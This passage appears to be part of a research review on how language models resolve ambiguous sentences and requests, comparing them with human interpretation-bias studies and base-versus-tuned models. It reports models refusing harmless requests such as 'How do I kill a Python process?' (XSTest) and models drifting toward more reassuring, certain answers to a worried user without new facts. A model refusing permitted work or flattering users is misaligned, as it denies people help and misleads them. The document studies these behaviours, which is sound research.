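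Context had almost no effect on either model. People attach "with a rifle" to the noun more often if the story has two poachers, because the phrase then helps to identify which one is meant. ChatGPT attached it to the noun 6% of the time regardless of the number of poachers, and Vicuna's rate moved only from 36% to 37%. The ChatGPT result is less informative because its test sentences contained "the dangerous poacher", and the adjective may already have identified which one was meant. Cai and colleagues removed the adjective when they tested Vicuna.

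The completion experiments gave much clearer results. ChatGPT gave a reason about Anna in 95% of its continuations of "Gary feared Anna because" and in none of its continuations of "Gary scared Anna because". Vicuna's figures were 89% and 1%. The verb almost completely determined the reading, as the cue-based theory would predict. These experiments also involved no question that could have prompted a yes.

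Even a little context can change what looks like a model's default interpretation. In the priming experiment, ChatGPT responded to words like "post" with the less obvious meaning 33% of the time without a prime, and 53% of the time after a sentence that used that meaning. The models' interpretations also depended on where the user claimed to be from. Vicuna gave the American meaning of words like "bonnet" 62% of the time when the user claimed to be American, and 33% when the user claimed to be British.

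Another experiment bears more directly on how literally a model takes people. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", ChatGPT assumed that the daughter received the candle 92% of the time. Given "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", it did so 56% of the time. People show the same difference, probably because leaving out a "to" is an easier mistake than adding one. Vicuna's figures were 54% and 47%, a difference too small to be reliable. Testing ChatGPT with only one type of mistake could have led to the conclusion that it corrects people nearly always or only about half the time, depending on the type.

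### Attachment in several languages

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*, tested five models on sentences such as "The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman." They adapted the materials from a 2015 study of people by Barbara Hemforth and colleagues. The models had to identify the relative clause and say which person it described. These are the percentages of high attachments, where the relative is the one who drank:

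| Model | English | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | 88 | 81 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 48 | 54 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

People in the 2015 study preferred low attachment in English and Spanish, and high attachment in French and German. All five models matched the human preference in English, but only Claude 3 Opus did so in all four languages, and it was close to evenly split in Spanish and French. The human result for Spanish conflicts with older research, including Cuetos and Mitchell's, so human preferences depend partly on the materials.

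The models rank in the same order in Spanish, French and German, and in nearly the same order in English. This suggests that each model has a general leaning towards high or low attachment, on top of the effect of the language. Developers are unlikely to have deliberately tuned a model to assume that the relative drinks rather than the actor. The two OpenAI models are also near opposite ends of the table, so models from the same developer don't necessarily lean the same way. The differences could come from pretraining text, from a side effect of tuning, or from how each model handled the instructions. The study included no base models, which could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

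Longer clauses, such as "who too frequently drank", made high attachment slightly more common, as they do in people. The results for Japanese and Korean are much less reliable, because the analysis excluded more than half of the responses, in which the models failed to identify the clause. Some answers came back in English, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the models were translating the sentences internally. In the remaining Korean responses, every model chose low attachment at least 87% of the time, as in English, although Korean speakers prefer high attachment.

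### Token probabilities in place of answers

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so forced-choice questions are unreliable for testing it. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) instead uses the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Its dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified sentences with more specific versions, such as "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash." The paper uses "underspecified" broadly enough to include some ambiguous sentences. Five of the six models tested had no instruction tuning.

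The first experiment tested whether a model gave a higher probability to text that labelled the two sentences correctly than to text with the labels swapped. Mistral 7B did so 74% of the time, Llama 2 7B 65%, and GPT-2 53%, barely above chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a subset of the sentences to look for default readings. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", they compared the probability of "That is, Andrei had a telescope" with that of "That is, Danny had a telescope". They expected a smaller gap here than after a sentence that specifies who had the telescope, such as "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope." No model had significantly smaller gaps for the underspecified sentences.

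The models did poorly even when the sentence left no doubt about its meaning. With no linking words between the sentence and its continuation, Mistral preferred the correct continuation only 48% of the time. With the most explicit wording it reached 69%, the best result of any model. Because the measure can't reliably detect a meaning stated outright, it reveals little about defaults. The models may commit to a default reading as firmly as if the sentence had stated it, which would explain the results, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

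A strong default would not necessarily be a mistake, either. Wildenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people also have default readings, and they expected these to cancel out because the experiment included both continuations. But they recorded the absolute size of each gap, so a preference in either direction would increase the average.

### When the prompt mentions ambiguity

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) studied pronouns using 962 sentences where the meaning favours one person and 968 where it doesn't. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is probably Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving.

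Given only the sentence and a question, Llama 3.1 70B chose the expected person in 90% of the clear cases and flagged 4% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o chose the expected person in 88% of the clear cases and flagged 23% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt offered "Ambiguous" as a possible answer, GPT-4o flagged 83% of the ambiguous sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell to 42%. With a prompt that began "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved", it flagged nearly 100% of the ambiguous sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell to 5%. Offering "Ambiguous" as an option hardly changed Llama's answers, though other prompts did. Like GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 became less accurate on the clear sentences when it flagged more of the ambiguous ones.

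People seemed to handle both kinds of sentence well, scoring 77% on the clear ones and 78% on the ambiguous ones. However, they answered on a five-point scale, and an answer such as "probably Matthew" could count both as correct for a clear sentence and as detecting the ambiguity in an unclear one. In most of these tests the models had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous", so they couldn't get credit for such answers. If only confident answers count, people's accuracy on the clear sentences falls to 51%. On the same five-point scale, GPT-4o did about as well as people on the clear sentences, but its answers, unlike theirs, changed little when the sentence became ambiguous.

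The prompt's large effect on the answers is the most useful finding for anyone measuring defaults. Su and Cardie's work has already shown that models can recognise ambiguity without acting on it. A single mention of ambiguity made GPT-4o refuse to choose in most of the cases where it had otherwise chosen. A tester who wants to know which reading a model prefers should therefore ask about ambiguity only after the model has responded to the request, preferably in a separate conversation.

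Names and pronouns also affected the results, even though they had nothing to do with the ambiguity. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o got 52% of the clear sentences about men right and 35% of those about women, while people got 53% and 49%.

### A speaker who can't be relied on

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave a model instructions to carry out instead of questions about sentences. In a block-building game, a speaker might say "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks. Then stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built." The second instruction doesn't give a colour, so the natural assumption is that the blocks should still be blue.

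One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details only when this assumption was correct. The other, Literal Lisa, gave 12 underspecified instructions, and the assumption was wrong for 8 of them. Each speaker also gave 8 complete instructions. After each attempt, the builder saw the intended structure, so it could learn how far to trust each speaker.

Nobody gave the models examples or told them how to fill in the gaps. With Pia, GPT-5.1 followed the natural assumption 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92%. The models were also less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People's confidence dropped the most. Confidence in complete instructions stayed high with both speakers.

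In a second version, the models could ask one question per structure. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. If the natural assumption is right with probability q, building without asking earns 20q − 10 points on average, while asking first earns 5. Asking scores higher on average only when q is below 0.75. A builder who understood the two speakers would never need to ask Pia anything, and would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

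No model did this. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions. Gemini asked each about 12, and Claude averaged 8.5 for Pia and 9.5 for Lisa. GPT-5.1 therefore lost points with Lisa, and Gemini lost points with Pia. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, so their reluctance to ask seems to depend on the penalty.

The 40 people who asked at least one question, half of the full group, asked Lisa questions on 37% of trials and Pia on 28%. They adjusted to the speaker more than the models did. The comparison is loose, because it leaves out the people who never asked, and because people faced no penalty for asking and got no answer.

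The experiment separates a model's first guess from its response to evidence that the guess is unreliable. GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence in Lisa the most but didn't ask her any questions. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have expected it to be the most careful of the three models. The models' explanations were no more reliable. All three models noticed that Pia was easier to follow, but they wrongly said that Lisa left out information more often.

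The researchers chose these three models partly because their confidence ratings fell when instructions were incomplete. Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 reported maximum confidence throughout a pilot, so the gap between ratings and actions could be different in other models. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning made GPT-5.1 less likely to ask or Gemini more likely to.

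### What carries over to models

Forced choice works with any model that answers questions, and it is practical to run thousands of trials. The results from Vicuna and DUST suggest asking about each reading in turn, and including sentences with only one possible meaning to check that the method can detect that meaning.

Completion may be the most suitable task, because base models complete text by design and Cai and colleagues got tuned models to do it by asking them to. An ordinary request is also a kind of completion test, since the model's response shows which reading it followed, so the reading share is closer to a completion rate than to an answer about meaning.

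Priming is easier to control in models than in people, who can't forget the previous trial. A model without a memory feature starts afresh in each new conversation, so the tester can add examples of the less favoured reading one at a time and count how many it takes to change the model's choice. This would show how firm a default is, not just how often the model chooses it. But a default that persists despite such examples isn't necessarily a disposition. In the block game, Claude's steady 92% could equally reflect a failure to learn from feedback.

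Reading times can't be used to study chat models in the same way, since a model's response time is little evidence of how it understood any particular word. The closest substitute is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next word. If a base model has processed "the daughters of the colonel who" and gives "was" a higher probability than "were", it may be taking "who" to mean the colonel, or "was" may just be a more common word. Testing "the daughter of the colonels who" as well helps to separate these explanations.

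Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "were" a probability of 0.10 and "was" 0.20. The log-odds of high attachment are then log(0.10/0.20), or −0.69. After "the daughter of the colonels who", suppose that "was" gets 0.24 and "were" 0.06. Here "was" indicates high attachment, so the log-odds are log(0.24/0.06), or 1.39. The average of the two log-odds is 0.35. If "was" has the same advantage as a word in both versions, averaging cancels it. An average of 0.35 corresponds to high attachment about 59% of the time, compared with 33% from the first version alone.

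Surprisal is hard to measure in many commercial models because the companies don't release the word probabilities needed to calculate it. Tuning mostly trains a model on its replies, so it might change how the model acts on a request without much changing how it predicts the request's words. For an assistant, it is probably more informative to measure how likely the reply is to open with, for example, a list of suggestions or an edit to the file. Even these probabilities may not match people's sense of when a request is unclear. Bila and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probabilities predicted people's clarification questions poorly unless the tester restricted the possible answers to a short list.

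A bigger obstacle is the sentences used. A model's choice of whether the hunter or the poacher had the rifle doesn't reflect caution, literalness or any other trait that a developer might want. Attachment experiments can show that a model has a stable preference, but connecting a preference to a trait requires sentences where choosing one reading over another would reflect that trait.

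## Tests that read anxiety or caution from ambiguous words and scenes

Clinical psychologists already use ambiguous scenes in which a person's interpretation may reflect a trait. In a typical item, a participant imagines walking up to some friends at lunch, who stop talking. The friends may be about to offer a seat, or they may have been saying something unkind. A participant who repeatedly picks the unkind explanation probably expects rejection more than most people do. Psychologists call this consistent tendency an interpretation bias, and they have studied for decades whether it is associated with anxiety, low mood or aggression.

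### From single words to social scenes

The simplest tests use words that sound alike. Participants hear a word that could be "die" or "dye", or "pain" or "pane", and write it down, so the spelling shows which meaning they took. Schoth and Liossi (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms for Exploring Biased Interpretation*, describe 45 kinds of test. They note that the threatening and neutral words in this one often differ in how common they are, so someone who writes "die" may just be choosing the more familiar word.

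Comparing anxious people with a control group removes much of this problem, because a word's general frequency affects both groups. But patients also hear words about their illness more often than other people do, so Schoth and Liossi suggest adding a control group of health-care workers, who know the same words but don't have the illness. This control is imperfect because medical training may teach people to err on the side of caution, which would also favour the medical meaning.

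Ambiguous sentences can cover a wider range of threats. Constans (1999), in *Interpretation biases in social anxiety*, describes a 1991 study by Eysenck and colleagues of people with generalised anxiety disorder, which involves persistent worry about many things. Those who worried mainly about their health were about as biased on sentences about social threats as on sentences about health. Test-anxious students had a narrower bias, towards threats to their self-image. Only the first pattern would meet the standard for a tuned disposition, which has to appear across unrelated requests.

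*Negative Interpretation Bias in Social Phobia* (Amin, 1998) used 22 ambiguous scenes, 15 of them social. Participants ranked a positive, a negative and a neutral explanation by how likely each was to come to mind, first for themselves and then for a typical person. People with generalised social phobia, an intense fear of most social situations, tended to choose the negative explanation for social scenes, while people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and people without an anxiety disorder did not. The bias was specific to scenes about the participants themselves, so it wasn't general pessimism.

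In *Developing a measure of interpretation bias for depressed mood*, Berna, Lang and colleagues (2011) tried out 55 everyday scenes and kept the 24 that best separated people with high and low depression scores. One was "It's New Year's Eve. You think about the year ahead of you." They then asked 208 students to imagine each scene and rate how pleasant the image was. Students with higher scores on a standard depression questionnaire tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.48). On a nine-point scale, the 70 students with the highest depression scores averaged 5.03 and the 74 with the lowest averaged 5.84. This gap of 0.99 standard deviations is large, but it would be smaller if the comparison included the students in the middle.

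A student with low mood might give a low rating because they imagined a worse year, or because they imagined the same year and took less pleasure in it. Berna and colleagues therefore asked 41 people to write down what they had imagined. Raters who didn't know anyone's depression score sorted the descriptions. People with high depression scores gave negative descriptions for 10.7 of the 24 scenes on average, and those with low scores for 6.8, a gap of 1.24 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the interpretations themselves differed, though the high-scoring group had only ten people.

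Hostile attribution, studied by Kenneth Dodge and others, is the tendency to assume that other people mean harm. Tests of it separate interpretation from reaction more directly. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used one. Participants read 15 short scenes, such as walking past a group of teenagers and hearing them laugh. They explain why the people acted that way, then say how they would respond. Trained raters score the first answer for hostility and the second for aggression, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.73 respectively, so a person can score high on one and low on the other.

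### How much one answer is worth

The 24 scenes in the test for low mood have a good internal consistency of 0.82, but only because the test adds up many weak items. By the standard formula, the average correlation between two scenes is only about 0.16. A test with five such scenes would have a consistency of about 0.49, and a single scene would reveal very little about the person. There is no obvious reason to expect a single vague request to reveal more about a language model.

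Some tests are unreliable even with many items. In *Reliability and validity of four cognitive interpretation bias measures*, Duken, Moriya and colleagues (2025) gave four tests for social anxiety to 94 young adults twice, about a week apart. One test measured how much faster people completed a word that gave a scene a bad ending than a word that gave it a good ending. People's overall speeds were very consistent, but the difference between their two speeds was not, and its correlation from one week to the next was −0.24. Most of the variation in each speed came from how quickly the person responded in general, so subtracting one speed from the other left mostly noise. Comparisons of token probabilities in models could have the same problem, so they need a similar check.

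In another test, participants made a sentence from five of six jumbled words, such as "will people my mistakes notice talents", while remembering a six-digit number. The share of negative sentences had a test–retest reliability of 0.85 and correlated about 0.7 with social anxiety. A questionnaire in which people ranked explanations was about as reliable, and its scores correlated with social anxiety at 0.67 in the first session and 0.60 in the second.

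Duken and colleagues warn that some of this agreement may come from similar wording in the test and the anxiety questionnaire used to validate it. One jumbled sentence could be unscrambled as "talking with people is difficult", while the questionnaire included "I find it difficult to talk with people". Participants may also notice what the test is about and answer to suit their self-image.

### Training people to interpret scenes differently

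Cognitive bias modification for interpretation tries to change these interpretations directly. Participants practise resolving many ambiguous scenes in a benign way. Researchers then check whether participants interpret new scenes differently and whether their anxiety or mood improves. This is the closest human counterpart of tuning a model, because researchers change the default first and then look for a change in the trait.

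Training reduces negative interpretations much more than it reduces anxiety. Sicouri, Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive bias modification of interpretations for anxiety and depression*, combined 36 studies of children and adolescents. Training reduced negative interpretations by 0.78 standard deviations compared with control groups. Anxiety improved by only 0.16, which was not statistically significant, and depression didn't improve at all. Only nine of the studies measured anxiety with a validated questionnaire, and five measured depression, so a small benefit is still possible. The 0.78 may overstate the effect, because the control groups in ten studies practiced negative interpretations, which could have made their interpretations more negative.

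Results for people with diagnosed or serious symptoms are more encouraging but unreliable. Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, estimate that interpretation training reduces the symptoms of social anxiety disorder by 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84), but they have low or very low confidence in this estimate. They also reviewed attention training, a related method, and found that teaching people to look towards negative material helped about as much as teaching them to look away from it. Both effects were small and uncertain, but their similarity suggests that any benefit may not depend on which bias people learned.

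In *Cognitive bias modification for adult's depression*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed only ten trials and found a much larger effect of interpretation training, 1.45 standard deviations. Across all types of bias training, the effect was 1.11 in the laboratory and 0.28 at home. The setting or the contact with researchers may explain some of that difference.

It is also unclear whether people feel better because they interpret things differently. *Effects of a Smartphone-Based, Multisession Interpretation-Bias Modification for Anxiety* cites two studies in which changed interpretations accounted for the change in anxiety and one in which they didn't.

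An interpretation can be a useful sign of a trait even if changing the interpretation doesn't change the trait. In *Interpretation bias in preschool children at risk for anxiety* (2012), a study of 131 children, those who gave threatening endings to unfinished stories had more anxiety symptoms a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial symptoms. Tuning a model may likewise change the sign without changing the trait. For example, a developer could train a model to read a few hundred vague requests charitably and find it just as suspicious in other situations.

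### A harmless request with a violent word

Safety tuning teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also lead them to refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. XSTest, a set of prompts from 2023, uses harmless questions like this one to find models that refuse too readily, and includes unsafe requests for comparison.

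If a model refuses, it may have taken the question as a threat. It may also have understood the question correctly and refused out of caution. A simple decision rule shows how far apart these can be. Let p be the probability the model gives to the violent reading, C the cost of helping someone violent, and H the cost of refusing a harmless request. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

p > H / (H + C)

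If helping a violent person is 99 times as bad as refusing a programmer, refusing is the better choice whenever the violent reading is more than 1% likely. A model that assigned the harmless reading a 98% probability would still refuse. Its interpretation would be sensible, and the refusal would result from how it weighs the two mistakes. Models may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows that a refusal rate doesn't measure how often a model interprets a request as a threat.

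The reply's content can help show how the model read the request. A refusal to help hurt anyone suggests the violent reading, while a warning about losing unsaved work suggests that the model understood the request and was being cautious. Many refusals are too generic to tell, so a tester could also vary the request. Replacing "kill" with "terminate" keeps the task the same, so if the refusals stop, the word was responsible. Adding "it's frozen and using all my server's memory" almost rules out the violent reading. If the model still refuses "kill" with that detail added but accepts "terminate", it is probably reacting to the word itself, which would be a narrow habit rather than a general tendency to see threats. If it refuses both, caution about the technical task is more likely.

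### How models explain other people's behaviour

Tests that use social scenes are closer to the clinical tests. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight tuned models MentalLoom, a set of 604 short accounts of ambiguous encounters in which another person did something to the narrator. The first prompt asked for as many plausible explanations as the model could think of. In some versions, the narrator mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety before describing the same encounter. Another model labelled the explanations, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample.

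The pooled percentages of explanations were:

| Explanation | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative overall | 30.5 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| Positive overall | 17.6 | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| Negative towards the narrator | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Positive towards the narrator | 18.2 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

Without a disclosure, the models gave more negative explanations than positive ones, but their explanations were more often favourable to the narrator than unfavourable. The scoring rules help explain this. An explanation counts as negative overall if it involves any distress or difficulty, even alongside something positive, and it counts as positive towards the narrator if it is reassuring. "She was exhausted and it had nothing to do with you" could be negative on the first measure and positive on the second.

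The 30.5% figure doesn't show that the models are pessimistic, either. The researchers kept only accounts that allowed a natural negative explanation, and they asked for a list, which shows what a model can generate more than what it would default to. They also had no human comparison group. In the study by Berna and colleagues, even people with low depression scores gave negative descriptions for about 28% of scenes, though the scenes and scoring were too different for a direct comparison.

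When the narrator disclosed depression, the share of negative explanations rose by about 8 percentage points and the share favourable to the narrator rose by about 2. The rise in negative explanations ranged from under 4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to more than 16 for Qwen3-8B. When the narrator disclosed social anxiety, two of the eight models became slightly less negative. These shifts measure how the models respond to information about the user. In the clinical tests, the anxious or depressed person does the interpreting, so the condition with no disclosure is the closest counterpart to those tests.

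Later prompts were closer to an ordinary request. The narrator kept returning to the encounter, asked what the model thought explained it, and finally said they needed a clear answer. Fong and colleagues scored each explanation +1, 0 or −1 for its attitude to the narrator, then multiplied the score by 1/3 if the model presented the explanation as possible, 2/3 if likely and 1 if nearly certain. Without a disclosure, the average score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% over the conversation, although the narrator had added no facts about the encounter. When the narrator disclosed social anxiety, it rose from 5.2% to 23.4%. The models also gave less certain and less favourable answers when the final question came without the earlier conversation. The question's wording can't explain this difference, but a tendency to reassure a worried user could.

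In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave ambiguous social situations open. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 questions about romance, teachers, work and friendship. One question was what it meant that a date had laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

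Under the study's strict standard, a response failed if it recommended any action that assumed a particular interpretation, even if it also admitted doubt. The model settled on a single account of what had happened in 29 responses (40%) and gave advice that assumed one in 63. The system prompt also described the model's job as helping someone interpret the situation, which encourages an answer. The first author coded the responses alone, and the study reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. The responses date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models.

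Models built on the user's suspicion more often when the question was in the first person (36% of responses) than when it was in the third (19%). They replaced that suspicion with a different but equally definite account less often in the first person (8%) than in the third (17%).

The two studies seem to disagree because they set different tasks. Fewer than 5% of the initial explanations in MentalLoom expressed high certainty, but a model that has to list several explanations will naturally present each as a possibility. A model that has to say what a goodbye meant is under pressure to choose. Neither result measures how readily models commit to an interpretation in general.

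### Checking a test against the trait

Clinical researchers can claim that their tests measure something about a person because they compare the results with separate evidence, such as a diagnosis, a symptom questionnaire or later anxiety. Fong and colleagues checked that their labels matched psychologists' judgement. That supports the claim that an explanation was negative, but it doesn't show that a model which gives many negative explanations is more cautious or suspicious in anything else it does. Yuan and colleagues had no outside measure of a trait either.

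The small number of models is another obstacle. The correlation of −0.48 between mood and pleasantness ratings came from 208 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.58 to −0.37. With eight models, the same correlation would have an interval from about −0.89 to +0.34, which includes zero. Sampling each model thousands of times would make its score more precise but would not add models, and models from the same family may not be fully independent cases.

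*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) compared models' anxiety scores with their answers to ambiguous questions. The study gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models and kept the 6 whose answers stayed stable when the wording and the order of the options changed. The two models without reinforcement learning from human feedback had the highest anxiety scores, but they also differed from the others in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that such training reduces anxious answers.

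The researchers then placed anxious or neutral text before questions that didn't include enough information to answer, such as whether a grandson or a grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone. Answers were slightly more biased after prompts that produced higher anxiety scores, but neutral prompts increased bias about as much as anxious ones when compared with no added text. The scoring also counted either person as a biased answer, even the grandson, who goes against the stereotype, so the test measured willingness to guess at least as much as prejudice.

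The anxiety score was also a self-description, and Contreras found that models' self-descriptions barely predict how people rate their behaviour. A more convincing check would compare interpretations with what the same model does in unrelated tasks, or use models trained to have a known trait.

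## The same model compared before and after tuning

Developers of open models often release a base model and a tuned version of it. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so a tester can give them the same ambiguous items and see how the share of each reading changes, without counting anything in that text.

If the default reading reflects only corpus frequency, or if tuning only sharpens the base model's probabilities, the tuned model will usually favour the same reading as the base model. A shift towards the other reading is therefore better evidence of a preference. The exception is when one reading's probability is split among many wordings, because sharpening can then reverse which reading is favoured.

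Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Models had to label sentences X or Y according to an unstated rule. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so its label could depend on either, and only more examples can show which. With up to 20 examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had been trained with human feedback, did better than both the ordinary davinci model and the human participants. But training with human feedback made a smaller model, curie, worse at the task.

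The researchers suspected that the feedback data happened to contain ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 such examples, and it caught up with text-davinci-002 on rules not in its training set. Fine-tuning on unambiguous versions of the same examples didn't help.

This is good evidence that tuning can teach a model to work out which reading a user intends, but it provides little evidence about which reading the model picks by default, when it has no clues about the user's intent. People did have such a default in one task, where the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation. Participants applied that rule every time without an instruction, while the models didn't.

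### The chat format

Some of the base models in that study often produced letters other than X or Y, because a base model may continue a prompt without answering it. Tuned models learned from conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers around each turn, and many base models have rarely or never seen those markers.

A tester can give both models identical text so that only their parameters differ, but then one model is reading an unfamiliar layout. Giving each model the format that suits it avoids this problem, but the format may then cause some of the difference. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used identical passages for 41 open models. Because this could put the tuned models at a disadvantage, the researchers retested 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own chat format.

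The chat template alone may also narrow a model's answers. *The Price of Format* (2025) tested this by giving tuned models the full template, the same template with meaningless markers, and plain text with labels such as "User" and "Assistant". Later researchers cite it as evidence that chat templates reduce variety.

It helps to measure the tuned model twice, in plain text and in its chat format. Suppose the base model follows reading A 60% of the time in plain text, and the tuned model follows it 70% of the time in plain text and 95% in chat. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.94, so most of the change appears only in chat. That part still comes from tuning, which taught the model how to respond to the chat format's markers. But it is part of how the model behaves as an assistant, and a tester who used only plain text would miss it.

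### Fifty translations of each sentence

The most direct comparison of reading shares comes from *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CHA-Gen, a set of 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous. They started from 18 grammatical patterns that can produce two readings. In an English equivalent, "saw the child with a telescope" has two readings, while the researchers treat "saw the child with a bag" as having only one sensible reading. Language models generated most of the examples, and two people reviewed the ones that an automatic check had labelled ambiguous.

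Asking models directly whether a sentence was ambiguous didn't work well. Twelve tuned models were right between 43% and 63% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 58%. The researchers therefore had each model translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times, since English often forces a translator to choose one of the readings that the Chinese leaves open.

To group the translations by meaning, the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge whether pairs of translations were equivalent, used 200,000 of its judgements to train a smaller classifier, and then clustered the translations that the classifier matched. From the clusters they calculated semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings:

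semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of translations with meaning i. The entropy is 0 if all 50 translations mean the same thing, and log 2, or 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings. Different wordings of the same meaning don't increase the entropy, so it measures variety in interpretation better than a count of distinct texts does.

Tuning reduced the entropy sharply. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 1.53 to 0.42, which is roughly equivalent to going from 4.6 equally common meanings per sentence to 1.5. This drop does not by itself show that the base model kept both readings of an ambiguous sentence and that tuning removed one.

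But those figures average over ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and the two kinds behaved much alike:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Tuned | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences | 1.61 | 0.44 | 73% |
| Unambiguous sentences | 1.31 | 0.38 | 71% |

The base model spread its translations over several meanings even when the Chinese had only one reading. Tuning reduced entropy on these unambiguous sentences by about four-fifths as much as on ambiguous ones, so that much of the drop can't come from losing a second reading. Some of the base model's extra entropy probably came from translation errors. Its translations scored worse on average than the tuned model's on an automatic quality measure, although the best of its 50 was usually better.

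Tuning seems to have reduced variety in general, with no special effect on ambiguity. In all five pairs of base and tuned models, entropy fell by nearly the same percentage on both kinds of sentence, with a difference of less than three points. The gap between the two kinds also shrank, from 0.30 to 0.06. Mo and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence induced by tuning, but a similar percentage drop in both would shrink the gap anyway.

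### The cat and its owner

Mo and colleagues also report how often each reading of five ambiguous phrases occurred. One phrase translates word for word as "protect owner *de* cat", where *de* attaches a description to the noun after it. The phrase means "the cat that protects its owner" if the description is "protect owner", and "protect the owner's cat" if the description is just "owner".

The table gives the percentages for the first and second reading of three phrases, before and after tuning. The two percentages don't always add up to 100, because some translations were poor or expressed neither reading.

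| Readings | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat that protects its owner / protect the owner's cat | 36/46 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 | 40/42 → 100/0 | 4/86 → 0/100 |
| Fully sealed packages / all the sealed packages | 62/26 → 100/0 | 24/70 → 96/4 | 18/60 → 0/76 | 52/38 → 100/0 |
| The old man received help / the old man gave help | 34/46 → 0/100 | 22/62 → 0/100 | 36/12 → 22/74 | 68/14 → 100/0 |

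Tuning concentrated each Qwen3 model on a single reading of the phrase about the cat, but the two models settled on different readings. The larger model's result is easy to explain, because its base model already preferred "protect the owner's cat" by 43 translations to 2, and sharpening would strengthen that preference. Even if the odds hadn't changed, a set of 50 new translations would leave out the rarer reading about 10% of the time.

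The smaller model's result is harder to explain by sharpening. Its base version split 18 to 23, which is too close to tell which reading it favoured, but the tuned version chose the protective cat 50 times out of 50. That result is unlikely unless the tuned model chooses the protective cat at least 94% of the time. Even if the base model's true rate for that reading were 59%, about the highest that an 18 to 23 split allows, sharpening would have to raise the base probabilities to nearly the eighth power to reach 94%. Something else probably contributed, such as a preference for that reading or a difference in how many wordings each reading has.

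A shared preference alone doesn't fit both models' results, but a shared preference combined with sharpening does. Without sharpening, the preference would have to add about 3.0 to the log-odds of the protective cat to raise the smaller model's probability to 94%, given its base odds of 36 to 46. Adding 3.0 in the larger model would have produced a nearly even split, but its tuned version never chose that reading. If tuning instead cubed the base probabilities and added 3.5 to the log-odds, the smaller model would choose the protective cat 94% of the time and the larger one about 0.3% of the time. The opposite outcomes are therefore evidence against a shared preference strong enough to override the base model, but not against a weaker one that only decides close cases.

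The other phrases partly support both explanations. Across all five phrases and four models, tuning kept the base model's more common reading in 16 of 20 cases, as sharpening predicts. Two of the four exceptions began close to even. The other two are clear reversals. Qwen3-14B went from 24/70 to 96/4 on the packages, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 36/12 to 22/74 on the old man. Other models moved the opposite way on the same phrases, so the reversals don't suggest one preference shared across the family.

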